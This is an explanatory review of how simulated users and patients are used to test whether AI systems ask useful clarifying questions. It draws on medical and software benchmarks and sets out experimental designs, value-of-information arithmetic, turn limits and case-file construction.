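# Simulated users and patients for testing how AI systems gather information

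## Why an unanswered question cannot be scored by its outcome

Simulated users and patients are language models that play a person so that evaluators can test another AI system in conversation. Evaluators use them to study information gathering, meaning whether a system asks for a fact it needs but lacks, such as a symptom, an order number or the step where a pupil went wrong, and then does better because it asked. Much of the work is in medicine, where schools have long tested students on people trained to act as patients.

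The smallest possible test of this kind has two messages. A person writes that they have a headache that won't go away, and the system asks when it began. A grader can judge whether the question is relevant, clear and something a doctor would ask, but not whether the person's reply would have led to better advice, because the test includes no reply and no advice.

The missing answer can affect the diagnosis. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, a dataset of diagnostic dialogues, describe two conversations that start from the same complaint, a headache of about three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness without treatment. One examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision, hears yes to each, and reaches the diagnosis. The other asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family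 history and settles on a tension headache. These dialogues are illustrations, not experimental results. A grader who saw only the question about stress would have little reason to mark it down, because it is an ordinary question to ask a person with a headache.

The *tested system* is the AI system whose information gathering is being evaluated. A *clarifying question* is one it asks to get information it needs before answering or acting. A *simulator* is a language model that plays the user or patient and answers those questions. A *standardized patient* is a person trained to portray a given medical case consistently. Both work from a *case file*, the written facts about the person and the problem. A *hidden fact* is anything in the file that the tested system can learn only by asking or being told, like the tender scalp in the headache case. The *outcome* is the result the evaluator scores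 at the end, such as a correct diagnosis, the right choice of care, or a completed refund.

Writers on medical education often use "simulated patient" to mean a human actor, so a paper that reports results "with simulated patients" may be describing people or software. The reader has to check the methods to find out which.

### What a grader of single responses can see

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, gives explicit credit for asking. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria across seven themes. One theme is context-seeking, which means noticing that key information is missing and seeking the most informative context. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the tested system writes one response. According to OpenAI, as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities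 of health AI systems* (2025), a second model, GPT-4.1, then checks the response against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, and the score is the total for the criteria met compared with the maximum possible. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that criteria can carry negative or positive points, so physicians can reward a response for asking about a missing fact and penalize one that proceeds without it.

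In HealthBench, the earlier turns of each conversation are fixed text, and the tested system writes only the last one. If it asks a question, it never receives an answer. The usual description of HealthBench as "multi-turn" is therefore likely to mislead.

OpenAI's later benchmark for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, keeps this arrangement. Its makers distilled the 525 cases from 15,079 clinician conversations (*MDIA*, 2026), and the tested system writes the next response in each case (InclusionMed Collaboration, *InclusionMed*, 2026). A model marks each criterion as met or not met, using the template from the original HealthBench, and the score is the sum of points divided by the maximum available (Dixit and Hosseini, *Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI added a set of mental health conversations (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026), and Dixit and Hosseini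 graded single responses to its 1,215 conversations in the same way.

Both older sets are still in use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists HealthBench and HealthBench Professional among the company's current evaluations. In November 2026 the InclusionMed group dropped the original from its index because it no longer separated eight models well enough, but kept the Professional version. OpenAI also had a panel of physicians compare model responses with responses that other physicians had written. The panel counted not seeking needed context as a failure, and found fewer such failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's responses than in the physicians' responses. This is good evidence that the model asks when doctors think it should, but it doesn't show what patients would have replied or whether the model would have used the replies well.

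Scores of this kind are still worth having because they are cheap to produce, anyone can rerun the test, and they show when a system never asks questions. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) acknowledge that a score from their rubric is a judgement about one response under given conditions and gives no direct evidence of benefit to patients.

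Even that judgement is coarse, because some criteria in HealthBench Professional ask for "at least one of the following" and give full credit for any item on the list. When Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items and regraded identical responses, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, although the ranking of the six models they compared stayed the same. If a criterion listed acceptable questions in this way, a harmless question would earn as much credit as the one that settles the diagnosis.

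### The review of 39 clinical benchmarks

Two widely repeated accuracy figures, 90% on medical knowledge and 45% on practice, seem to show that models do worse in practice than on exams. They come from a 2025 review by Gong, Bang and colleagues, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, which covers 39 benchmarks, of which 21 test knowledge, 15 test practice and three are hybrids. The review gives ranges of 84% to 90% for knowledge and 45% to 69% for practice. Chouayfati and colleagues shorten these to "up to 90%" and "roughly 45%", and attribute the drop to the interactive nature of diagnosis.

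The review does not support that reading. Its 45% comes from a single benchmark, DiagnosisArena, which consists of 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals. Practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases, so the low score is due in large part to the choice of cases. The 69% is a success rate for tasks in an electronic record system. The review counts HealthBench as a practice benchmark, at 60%, but that figure is the share of rubric points earned by single responses. Gong and colleagues themselves caution that the metrics are not directly comparable. The knowledge scores are also inconsistent, since the review's detailed table gives best results of between 61% and 79% for the four multiple-choice benchmarks it lists, all below the range in the abstract. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and by November 2026 the InclusionMed group found three medical knowledge benchmarks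 so saturated that it excluded them.

Gong and colleagues cite an earlier result that bears more directly on asking questions. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case vignettes and 62.7% in patient dialogues of several turns. This compares receiving the facts with having to collect them, but it does not measure the value of any particular question.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to price information before anyone obtains it. The value of a question is the expected result of the best decision after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, minus the expected result of the best decision now, minus the cost of asking:

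$$V(q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\max_{d}E[R\mid d,a]\;-\;\max_{d}E[R\mid d]\;-\;c(q)$$

In the formula, *q* is the question, *a* ranges over the possible answers, *d* ranges over the available decisions, *R* is the result, and *c* is the cost, which includes the person's time and patience.

Suppose a patient has either condition A, with probability 60%, or condition B, with probability 40%, and each needs a different action. A system that acts at once should treat for A, and it will be right 60% of the time. If one question separates the two conditions and patients always answer it accurately, a system that asks it will be right every time, a gain of 40 percentage points.

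Suppose instead that answers are 80% accurate, whichever condition the patient has. Out of 100 patients, 60 have A, and 48 of those give the answer that points to A. Of the 40 with B, 32 give the answer that points to B. A system that follows the answers treats 80 of the 100 patients correctly, so the gain is half what it was.

At 60% accuracy the gain disappears. The answer pointing to B now comes from 24 patients who have B and 24 who have A, so the system can do no better than treat everyone for A, as before.

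| Accuracy of the answers | Right decisions after asking | Gain before costs | Gain if asking costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 points | 35 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0 points | −5 points |

The question's wording and the grader's opinion of it are the same in every row, and only the person answering changes. If real patients are right 80% of the time, an evaluator who tests with a perfectly accurate simulator will report twice the benefit those patients would get.

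The formula also shows why a sensible question can have no value. If patients with A and patients with B would give the same date for the start of their headache, the date cannot change the decision, and asking for it only adds burden. *R* can also weigh errors by the harm they do instead of simply counting right answers. A missed arteritis may blind the patient and an unnecessary test does much less harm, so an evaluator who counts each as one error will undervalue the questions that help prevent the worse mistake.

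Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, turned something close to this calculation into a training method. They suspected that models seldom ask clarifying questions because the people who label training data compare only the next turn and tend to prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning over a question. For a query with several accepted answers, such as one where "football" could mean two sports, they simulated one user for each answer. Each user replied to the clarifying question, the model then answered, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. A direct answer's score was the share of users whose expected answer it matched. Ties went to the direct answer, which works like a very small penalty for asking. Models trained on these labels improved by 4 to 5% on F1, a measure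 of overlap between the answers given and the answers expected, over models trained on the usual single-turn labels.

Another reason to run the conversation to its end is that the formula assumes the system makes the best decision after each answer, and real systems often don't. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on financial questions, some of them ambiguous. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, which a single-response test would record as a large success. Yet when they did ask, they gave the correct final answer only 28% and 18% of the time, so the decision to ask was a poor guide to the outcome. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the bottleneck. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because in some of the failures the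 model had asked about the wrong thing and so received no useful reply.

### Four ways to supply the reply

The simplest reply is a fixed one that the test's author writes in advance. Su and Healey's test works nearly like this. A model compares the tested system's question with a stored one, returns the stored reply if the two mean the same, and otherwise returns the word "irrelevant". Every tested system that asks the expected question receives the same information, so the author controls the content almost completely. However, a good question that the author did not foresee gets no useful reply. Chouayfati and colleagues allow more flexibility by preparing a pool of patient utterances for each case, from which a model picks the one that fits the question.

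A simulator composes its replies during the conversation, so it can respond to questions nobody planned for. Once it is built, running more conversations takes little besides computing time. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) ran 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 artificial patients. The evaluator can also keep the simulator constant while changing something else. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), for example, compared two ways of prompting for better questions using the same simulator and the same reward. But the evaluator does not fully control what the simulator says. Fajardo and colleagues criticize earlier simulated patients for being too cooperative or revealing key information too early. If a patient mentions a tender scalp without being asked, asking about it looks unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' simulator had to know the target answer in order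 to reply as the right user, so they discarded any reply that contained it.

With standardized patients, the case file still fixes the facts, and training limits how much performances vary. The replies come from a person, who can hesitate, misunderstand or take offence. But staff must write detailed cases, actors must perform them one conversation at a time, and experts usually score the result. Fajardo and colleagues consider the method too slow for developers who revise a system repeatedly, and say it serves more as an occasional audit.

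Real users bring their own problems, vocabulary and gaps in knowledge. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) studied laypeople who used AI to understand their own health questions. It warns that automated tests may overestimate how much models help, because they are built on the assumption that people know which context to share. Recruiting real users takes money and time, and the evaluator has to protect real patients from bad advice. The evaluator also controls very little, since no two users present the same case. Users can report whether the conversation was helpful, but there is no case file to check the advice against, so the evaluator needs a clinician's assessment or a later diagnosis to learn whether it was right. A volunteer who acts out an assigned case gives the evaluator a case file, but has to describe symptoms that he or she has never felt.

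## Designing a comparison that shows whether asking helped

A system that correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 simulated patients after questioning them might have guessed most of those diagnoses from the opening messages alone. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter model only the opening information from MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical cases. The model still chose the right answer in roughly 60% to 70% of the cases. To find out how much the questions helped, an evaluator has to run the same system on the same cases under other conditions.

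### Five runs of the same cases

Five conditions are enough to separate what a system gains by asking questions from what it loses in the process. The results in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | What the tested system gets | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | The opening message only | 52 |
| Free to ask | The opening message and the simulator's replies to its questions | 70 |
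| Uninformative replies | A conversation of equal length whose replies add no facts | 54 |
| Clean list | The opening message and a plain list of the facts it elicited when free to ask | 78 |
| Full information | The whole case file | 88 |

The full-information condition adds 36 cases over the no-question condition (88 − 52), which is the most that asking could add for this system. Asking added 18 (70 − 52), half of that. Two of those 18 also appear when the replies contain nothing useful (54 − 52), so they come from the extra turns alone, perhaps because the system has more text in which to work through the problem. The other 16 come from the information in the simulator's replies.

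That leaves 18 cases that the system could have got right and didn't. With the clean list it gets 78 right, ten fewer than with the whole file. The list lacks only the facts that the system never elicited, so it missed those ten cases because it didn't have those facts. In the conversation it had the same facts as on the list but got eight fewer cases right, so it missed those eight because it used the facts badly. A developer would fix the first problem with better questions and the second with better handling of the answers.

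Each difference is a net figure, so it can be negative. If a system does better with the clean list than with the whole file, the extra facts probably distracted it. If it does worse with uninformative replies than when it asks no questions, the length of the conversation itself harms its answers.

### Setting up the runs

The instructions in the first two conditions should be the same except for the permission to ask. If the evaluator also tells the system to reason carefully in only one of them, the difference between their results will reflect both changes.

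To give an uninformative reply, the simulator should say "I'm not sure" or repeat something from the opening message. A plain "no" can be informative. For example, a "no" to a question about jaw pain is evidence against giant cell arteritis. Each conversation should have as many turns as the free conversation on the same case. A system may hedge after a string of unhelpful replies, so the scorer should require a definite answer in every condition.

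The clean list should come from the transcript of the free conversation, not from a new one. It contains every fact the simulator stated, including denials and anything it volunteered, but leaves out the system's questions and guesses. The evaluator gives the list to the system in a fresh session. If the simulator selects numbered facts from the case file, a script can compile the list. Otherwise a person or another model has to write it, and someone should check a sample of the lists for dropped or added facts.

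The whole file should contain only what the system could have obtained by asking. If it included a biopsy result that no patient would know, the ten cases in the example would partly measure the value of the biopsy.

With 100 cases, chance could account for the smaller differences. All five conditions use the same cases, so the evaluator can count only the cases whose result changed between two conditions. Suppose asking turned 24 wrong answers into right ones and six right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 18. If asking had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The eight cases lost through bad use might come from 14 changes in one direction and six in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in nine tests, so the evaluator would need several hundred cases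 to be confident that the loss was real.

Questions cannot improve the cases that the system already gets right without asking, so an evaluator may drop them. Some of the remaining cases would come out right on a second attempt anyway, because models vary from run to run. The evaluator should rerun the no-question condition on the selected cases to avoid attributing these chance improvements to asking.

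### When models were first told to ask

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published match to this design and the source of the fall from 82% to 62.7% that Gong and colleagues cite. It used 2,000 written cases, most of them from medical licensing questions. The tested model diagnosed from the simulator's first description alone, from a full conversation, from a one-paragraph summary of what the simulator had revealed, and from the original case. The study had no run with uninformative replies.

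A year earlier, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested models that could either ask a question or answer at each turn. On average, their accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when they answered immediately from the same opening information, although GPT-4 improved. In most cases, the models asked no questions.

Li and colleagues then looked for the cause in GPT-3.5's conversations. They removed repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, which is close to a clean list. This table shows their results and those of Johri and colleagues, as percentages of cases diagnosed correctly.

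| Model and test | No questions | Free to ask | Elicited facts as text | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MediQ, multiple choice | 45.6 | 42.2 | 47.9 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-v2-7b, Johri and colleagues, multiple choice | 44.8 | 42.6 | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4, Johri and colleagues, multiple choice | 52.0 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4, Johri and colleagues, no options given | 13.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 48.6 |

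The questions from GPT-3.5 and Mistral elicited useful facts, but the models failed to use them in a conversation. The third column shows this, because the same facts written as text gave better results than no questions at all. An evaluator with only the first two columns would conclude that the questions were useless.

GPT-4's results have a different pattern. Asking recovered a little over a third of the possible gain in both versions of the test. With answer options, GPT-4 lost 4.2 points by using elicited facts badly and 15.1 points by not eliciting others. Without options, it lost 21.4 points from facts it never elicited, and the loss from bad use was too small to distinguish from zero.

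Answer options let a model guess. In MediQ, GPT-3.5 got 36.7% right from the question and its options, with no information about the patient. When Johri and colleagues removed the options, GPT-4's score without asking questions dropped from 52% to 13.3%, so guessing contributed much less to its final score.

Li and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to benefit from asking questions. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and wrote its reasons, and the system averaged three such ratings to decide whether to continue asking. This closed about half of the gap between the model's performance with no questions and its performance with full information.

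Models released since then ask many more questions, and asking usually helps them in studies that include a no-question condition. But they still miss a large part of the information.

### Studies with only a conversation and a full file

Most recent studies compare two of the five conditions, a free conversation and full information. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with six models and 118 dental case reports. Each model wrote management plans either after questioning a simulator or after receiving the case directly. Another model scored the plans from 0 to 1 on criteria that dental experts had agreed on.

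GPT-5.2 scored 0.494 after a conversation and 0.706 with direct input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.351 and 0.692, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.222 and 0.581. MedGPT scored highest in both conditions, with 0.503 and 0.747. It is a medical model from Medlinker, which employs several of the study's authors.

The two conditions in Ma and colleagues' study cannot establish their conclusion that the main weakness is in gathering information and not in clinical reasoning. A model that asked for everything and then lost track of half the answers would show the same drop as one that asked too little. Only a run that gives the model a clean list of the answers it obtained would distinguish the two. Without a run in which the model asks no questions, it is also unclear how much the conversations helped.

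The same limit applies to *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 35% of final diagnoses right when it had to ask questions and 69% when it was given full information.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into conversations in which the tested model could question a simulator and request tests. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate of seven models when it had the whole case, at 83.9%, but came third in conversation, at 47.4%. GLM 5.3 Flash fell less, from 79.7% to 54.4%, and came first in conversation. These figures count partly correct diagnoses as right.

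The researchers then gave every model the transcripts of GLM's conversations, without its final diagnoses, and asked for a diagnosis. The weaker models improved most. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48%, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. GPT-6 Luna reached 56.3%, about the same as GLM itself. So most of the difference between these models in conversation came from the questions they asked and the tests they requested. The transcripts also contained GLM's written interpretations of the medical images, so the other models received a little of its reasoning as well as its evidence.

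Even with GLM's transcripts, every model scored 10 to 28 points lower than it did with the full case. Ravenda and colleagues attribute this gap to evidence that GLM never obtained. That probably explains much of it, but a model can also overlook a finding in a transcript of dozens of turns. Giving the models a clean list of the facts in GLM's transcripts would have shown how much each problem contributed.

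Swapping components between models can also be useful during development. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B ask the questions while GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis and checked whether the evidence supported it. This pair got 58.2% of cases right on average, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both jobs and 27.1% when the roles were reversed. *ALFA* (2025) isolates the wording of questions more narrowly, by replacing only the component that writes them and keeping the ones that decide when to stop and what to answer. *DiagTrace* (2026) removes diagnosis from the test by giving the model the correct diagnosis at the start and having it recover the evidence. This makes gathering easy to score, but the diagnosis also shows the model what to look for, and working that out is much of the difficulty in a real consultation.

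How a model uses the answers it receives is worth testing separately. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions and found that some identified the hidden object much more reliably than others. Su and Healey, who judged that their financial models were weakest at using answers, could have tested this by giving the models the stored reply regardless of what they had asked. Only 19% and 13% of all ambiguous turns, including those where the models failed to ask, ended in a correct answer, but these figures don't separate wrong questions from misused replies.

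### What the questions cost

The way an evaluator counts gains can hide how little the questions achieved. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested clarifying questions on software bugs by rewriting real bug reports to leave out information such as error messages. A model could ask questions once, before work began, and a simulator with the complete report replied. The same coding system then attempted every repair, so only the questions differed. A repair counted as a success if it passed the project's tests.

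| Who asked | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed | Gain over no questions | Questions per additional fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 7.2 points | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 13.2 points | 39 |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% | 14.4 points | 21 |
| Nobody (complete report) | 0 | 41.6% | 19.2 points | – |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues correctly report that their trained model reached 88% of the performance possible with complete reports (36.8% of bugs fixed, against 41.6%), but a system that never asks reaches 54% on the same measure. Of the gain that complete reports give over never asking, the trained model recovered 75% and GPT-5 recovered 69%. On the test's 250 bugs, the trained model fixed only three more than GPT-5. The two differ much more clearly in how many questions they asked.

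The rate of successful fixes levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of questions that the simulator could answer from the complete report fell. Harder bugs may also prompt more questions, so this pattern alone does not prove that the additional ones were worthless. But only 37% of GPT-5's questions asked for something that was both missing from the shortened report and available in the complete one, and the rest took up the user's time without supplying any of the missing information.

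The formula for the value of a question subtracts the burden of asking it, and we can do the same with the table. If each question burdens users as much as losing two percentage points of success, GPT-5 Nano's questions do more harm than good (7.2 − 10.4 = −3.2). GPT-5 keeps a gain of 3 points and the trained model one of 8.4. Nobody knows the right value for this burden in general, but an evaluator can report the value at which a system stops being worth using. Here it is about 2.6 points per question for GPT-5 and 4.8 for the trained model.

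Ma and colleagues instead divide the score by the number of turns. This ratio can reward a system for stopping early. A model that scores 0.30 in three turns gets 0.10 per turn, while one that scores 0.50 in ten turns gets 0.05, although most patients would prefer the second. Reporting the outcome and the number of questions separately is safer.

Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome, but acknowledge that real ones differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk. Asking when a headache began takes a few seconds, while a biopsy requires an appointment and a needle. GLM requested far more tests than any other model in Hx2Dx, so its lead might shrink if each test were penalized. A simulator can impose some of that burden directly by playing someone who loses patience.

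### Turn limits

Every test needs a limit on conversation length, and the limit affects the score. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, followed GPT-5.5 through 181 cases and asked for a diagnosis after each request for information. The model was right in 18.8% of cases after one request, 42% after six and 52.5% after twelve. An evaluator who stopped at six requests would have reported a score about ten points lower than one who stopped at twelve. Ling included only cases that the model could solve with full information, so these figures help show where it loses accuracy but do not estimate its accuracy in general.

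Published turn limits vary widely. Huang and colleagues stop most conversations after 10 turns, *ALFA* after 15, Long and colleagues after 16 and Ravenda and colleagues after 50. Raising the limit eventually stops helping. In the tests by Long and colleagues, success rose quickly over the first few turns and then flattened. Li and colleagues made a system ask a fixed number of questions in every case and found that accuracy dropped once the number became too high.

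Results also depend on whether the system can react to each answer. The models that Huang and colleagues tested often got more of the information they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. The software study allowed only one round of questions, which may have led to fewer fixes.

A sensible limit on the number of turns matches the intended use, such as how many questions a patient would tolerate before an appointment. The evaluator should tell the system the limit, require an answer when it is reached, and report how many conversations reached it. Plotting success against the number of turns shows whether a higher limit would have changed the result.

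### Measures of the process

The outcome shows whether a conversation worked but not why, so many studies also score the conversation itself. The most direct measure is the share of needed facts that the system elicited. If *E* is the set of facts relevant to a case and *Ê* is the set that the system elicited, Long and colleagues calculate

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|\hat{E}\cap E|}{|E|}$$

Within their test, successful conversations had higher coverage than failed ones, but coverage is a poor way to rank models. On skin cases, the small model Qwen2.5-3B elicited 74.1% of the facts but diagnosed only 11.5% of the patients correctly, while GPT-5 elicited 54.9% of the facts and diagnosed 75% correctly.

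Part of the problem is the list of needed facts. Long and colleagues note that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, and that experts may disagree about which are necessary. Facts also differ greatly in value. After three requests, GPT-5.5 had on average 2.09 new facts about each of Ling's cases and got 33.1% right. Ling then let the model see the completed case, without the diagnosis, and choose the most useful facts from it. With the same number of these facts, it got 63% right. No real questioner could match that, because the model chose after seeing every answer, but the comparison does show that counting facts misses much of what matters. The order of the facts can matter too. Huang and colleagues tested models on clinical decision trees, where one finding determines which question is relevant next. Models did worse after asking in the wrong order, even when they eventually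 had all the facts.

A second measure is the number of questions needed for each new fact. In Ling's test, 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, so the model needed about 1.7 requests for each. A quarter were for information the model already had, and the rest turned up nothing in the record. This measure helps identify wasted questions, and repeated ones are easy to correct. But a system could improve its score by asking only for facts that patients almost always have, such as their age or current medicines, and never asking about the rare symptom that would change the diagnosis.

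The software study shows that such scores can be poor predictors of whether a bug gets fixed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained one version of their model without the reward for answerable questions and another without the reward for relevant ones. Both versions asked roughly 0.85 answerable questions per bug on average. The first had the higher relevance score but led to fixes for 24.4% of bugs, compared with 32% for the second.

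The third measure is when the system stops. Huang and colleagues record whether the facts a model has at that point are sufficient to determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. They can judge this precisely because their problems are puzzles, equations and decision trees with known rules. Models almost always noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped too soon. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. In ordinary medicine, evidence seldom becomes sufficient at an exact point. An evaluator can approximate that point by giving the clean list to a strong reference model and checking whether it reaches the right diagnosis.

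Conversation length is a poor substitute for this check. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns in Hx2Dx, but their accuracy differed by almost 22 points. For most models, conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones.

A model that can solve a complete problem may still ask the wrong question when a fact is missing. *QuestBench* gives models reasoning problems that lack one necessary fact and asks them to choose the question that would supply it. Models chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on its logic and planning problems, and being able to solve the complete version did not ensure that they chose the right question.

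### Cases where the system should not ask

If every case in a test has a hidden fact that matters, a system that always asks will look good. The test therefore needs some cases whose opening message contains everything relevant. In these cases the no-question and full-information conditions are the same, so asking cannot improve the result and only lengthens the conversation.

Su and Healey's financial data contained both ambiguous and clear turns. As their models learnt to ask on the ambiguous turns, the share of clear turns on which they correctly answered at once fell by only one or two percentage points. Without the clear turns, the test could not have shown whether the models had learnt when to ask or just to ask more.

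Sometimes the user cannot supply a missing fact. For one bug in the software study, GPT-5 Nano asked only for things the report already stated, and GPT-5 asked only for things the user could not know. The trained model asked nothing. A grader who rewards any attempt to clarify would have ranked it last, even though the other models' questions gained nothing and it spared the user the effort of answering any.

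In some cases, the system should neither ask nor answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives a clinical model incomplete evidence and lets it answer, ask a question, or leave the decision to someone else. A person with crushing chest pain needs emergency care before a complete history, and questions cannot settle a diagnosis that depends on a scan. For such cases, the evaluator has to decide the right action in advance and score whether the system takes it, because a correct diagnosis after ten questions may come too late to help.

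## Writing the cases that simulated people answer from

All five conditions use the same case file, so an error in it affects them all. If the reference diagnosis is wrong, the scorer marks good answers as mistakes. If the file lacks something that a real patient would have mentioned, no question can reveal it.

### Where cases come from

Evaluators can adapt existing material or ask clinicians to write new cases.

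| Source | What it offers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A short history and an official answer | Models may have memorized the text; experts dispute some answers |
| Hospital records | Real patients in large numbers | Little everyday detail; doctors wrote much of the text after they knew the diagnosis |
| Published case reports | Detailed histories and well-confirmed diagnoses | The text is often online; the diseases are unusual |
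| Symptom databases | A definite answer about every listed symptom | Few diseases, and nothing about the person's life |
| New cases by clinicians | Unpublished text and full control of the facts | High cost, small numbers, patients who may be too typical |

The source of the cases can greatly change scores. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases drawn from two sets of exam questions, a set based on hospital records, and a set of published case reports. When the models had to question a simulator, most averaged above 50% on the exam cases, while average accuracy on the case reports was below 35%. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to exam text being tidier and to the models having probably seen similar questions in training. Case reports also tend to describe harder diseases, so the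 comparison cannot show how much familiarity contributed.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more direct test for memorized exam questions. The model gets only the answer choices and has to reproduce the question, which it could rarely do from medical knowledge alone.

Official answers to exam questions are not always reliable. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians worked through 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. On 97 of these, neither clinician reached the official answer. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so the rate for MedQA as a whole is probably lower, and some disagreements may reflect differences between British and American practice. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* also found some questions that could not be answered because they depended on a missing image or summary.

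Case reports have firmer diagnoses, often confirmed by a biopsy or another definitive test. But Ravenda and colleagues drew their cases from more than three decades of a leading journal and acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data. Newly written cases avoid this problem until someone publishes them, but writing them takes experts' time, and sets are often small, like the ten scenarios that doctors wrote for an Oxford trial with members of the public.

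### Two collections built from records

MTDiag, the source of the headache example, combines three kinds of case. The largest part is DDXPlus, a database of 1.3 million synthetic patients covering 49 diseases. Chouayfati and colleagues added 68,346 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and 415 cases from a set of 392 published reports.

They wanted hospital patients who could plausibly have consulted a chatbot instead. They started with 425,087 emergency visits and removed people who arrived by ambulance, reported pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate resuscitation. They also kept only one visit per patient. These filters remove many of the emergencies in which a system should stop asking questions and send the person for care, so testing that decision requires other cases.

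For the 49,440 remaining patients who went home from the emergency department, the reference answer is the emergency doctor's diagnosis. For the 18,906 who were admitted to the hospital, it is the diagnosis at discharge. Chouayfati and colleagues kept an admitted patient only if a discharge diagnosis matched one that the emergency doctors had already made. They considered it unfair to expect a model to find what those doctors could not, but acknowledged that the rule may skew the data in the model's favour. The rule excludes patients whose first doctors missed the diagnosis, some of whom might have benefited most from better questions.

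*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller collection with more detail about each patient. Its main group is 437 adults from MIMIC-III, an older set of intensive care records from the same hospital. The researchers stored each patient's symptoms, history, medicines and other facts as a network of 9,682 items and 19,752 links. A language model extracted about 74% of the items from written notes, mainly discharge summaries. To test whether the results hold elsewhere, the researchers added 119 patients from published case reports and 67 inpatients from a Chinese hospital, mostly adolescents, whose psychological records they translated into English.

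The main group of patients fits its task poorly. Niu and colleagues told each tested system to conduct an outpatient consultation of up to 15 turns, but these patients had been ill enough for intensive care. Some probably could not have held such a conversation when they arrived. The researchers describe excluding only patients under 18 from this group, whereas Ravenda and colleagues removed every case in which the patient could not speak to the doctor.

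### Dividing the file

A case file needs at least four parts, and each should go only to the component that needs it. The table divides the headache case this way, with a few invented details.

| Part | Content | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | A headache for about three weeks that won't go away | The tested system, at the start |
| Hidden facts | Tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing, changes in vision, no recent injury | The simulator |
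| Facts the person does not know | Blood test and biopsy results | A separate source of test results, if the system may order tests |
| Reference answer | Giant cell arteritis, which needs urgent treatment | The scorer |

Ravenda and colleagues write the same division as

$$c=(x_0,\;S,\;R,\;d^*)$$

Here *c* is the case and *x₀* is a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and complaint. *S* is the patient's script, *R* is the register of examinations and tests with their results, and *d\** is the reference diagnosis. The script contains only what a patient could plausibly report, so asking the patient cannot produce a biopsy result.

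The opening message should be what the person would say first. In DDXPlus, it is instead a symptom chosen at random from those the patient has, so a patient with severe chest pain might begin by mentioning a cough. Chouayfati and colleagues kept the random choice for consistency, although they note that the chosen symptom has no special clinical importance.

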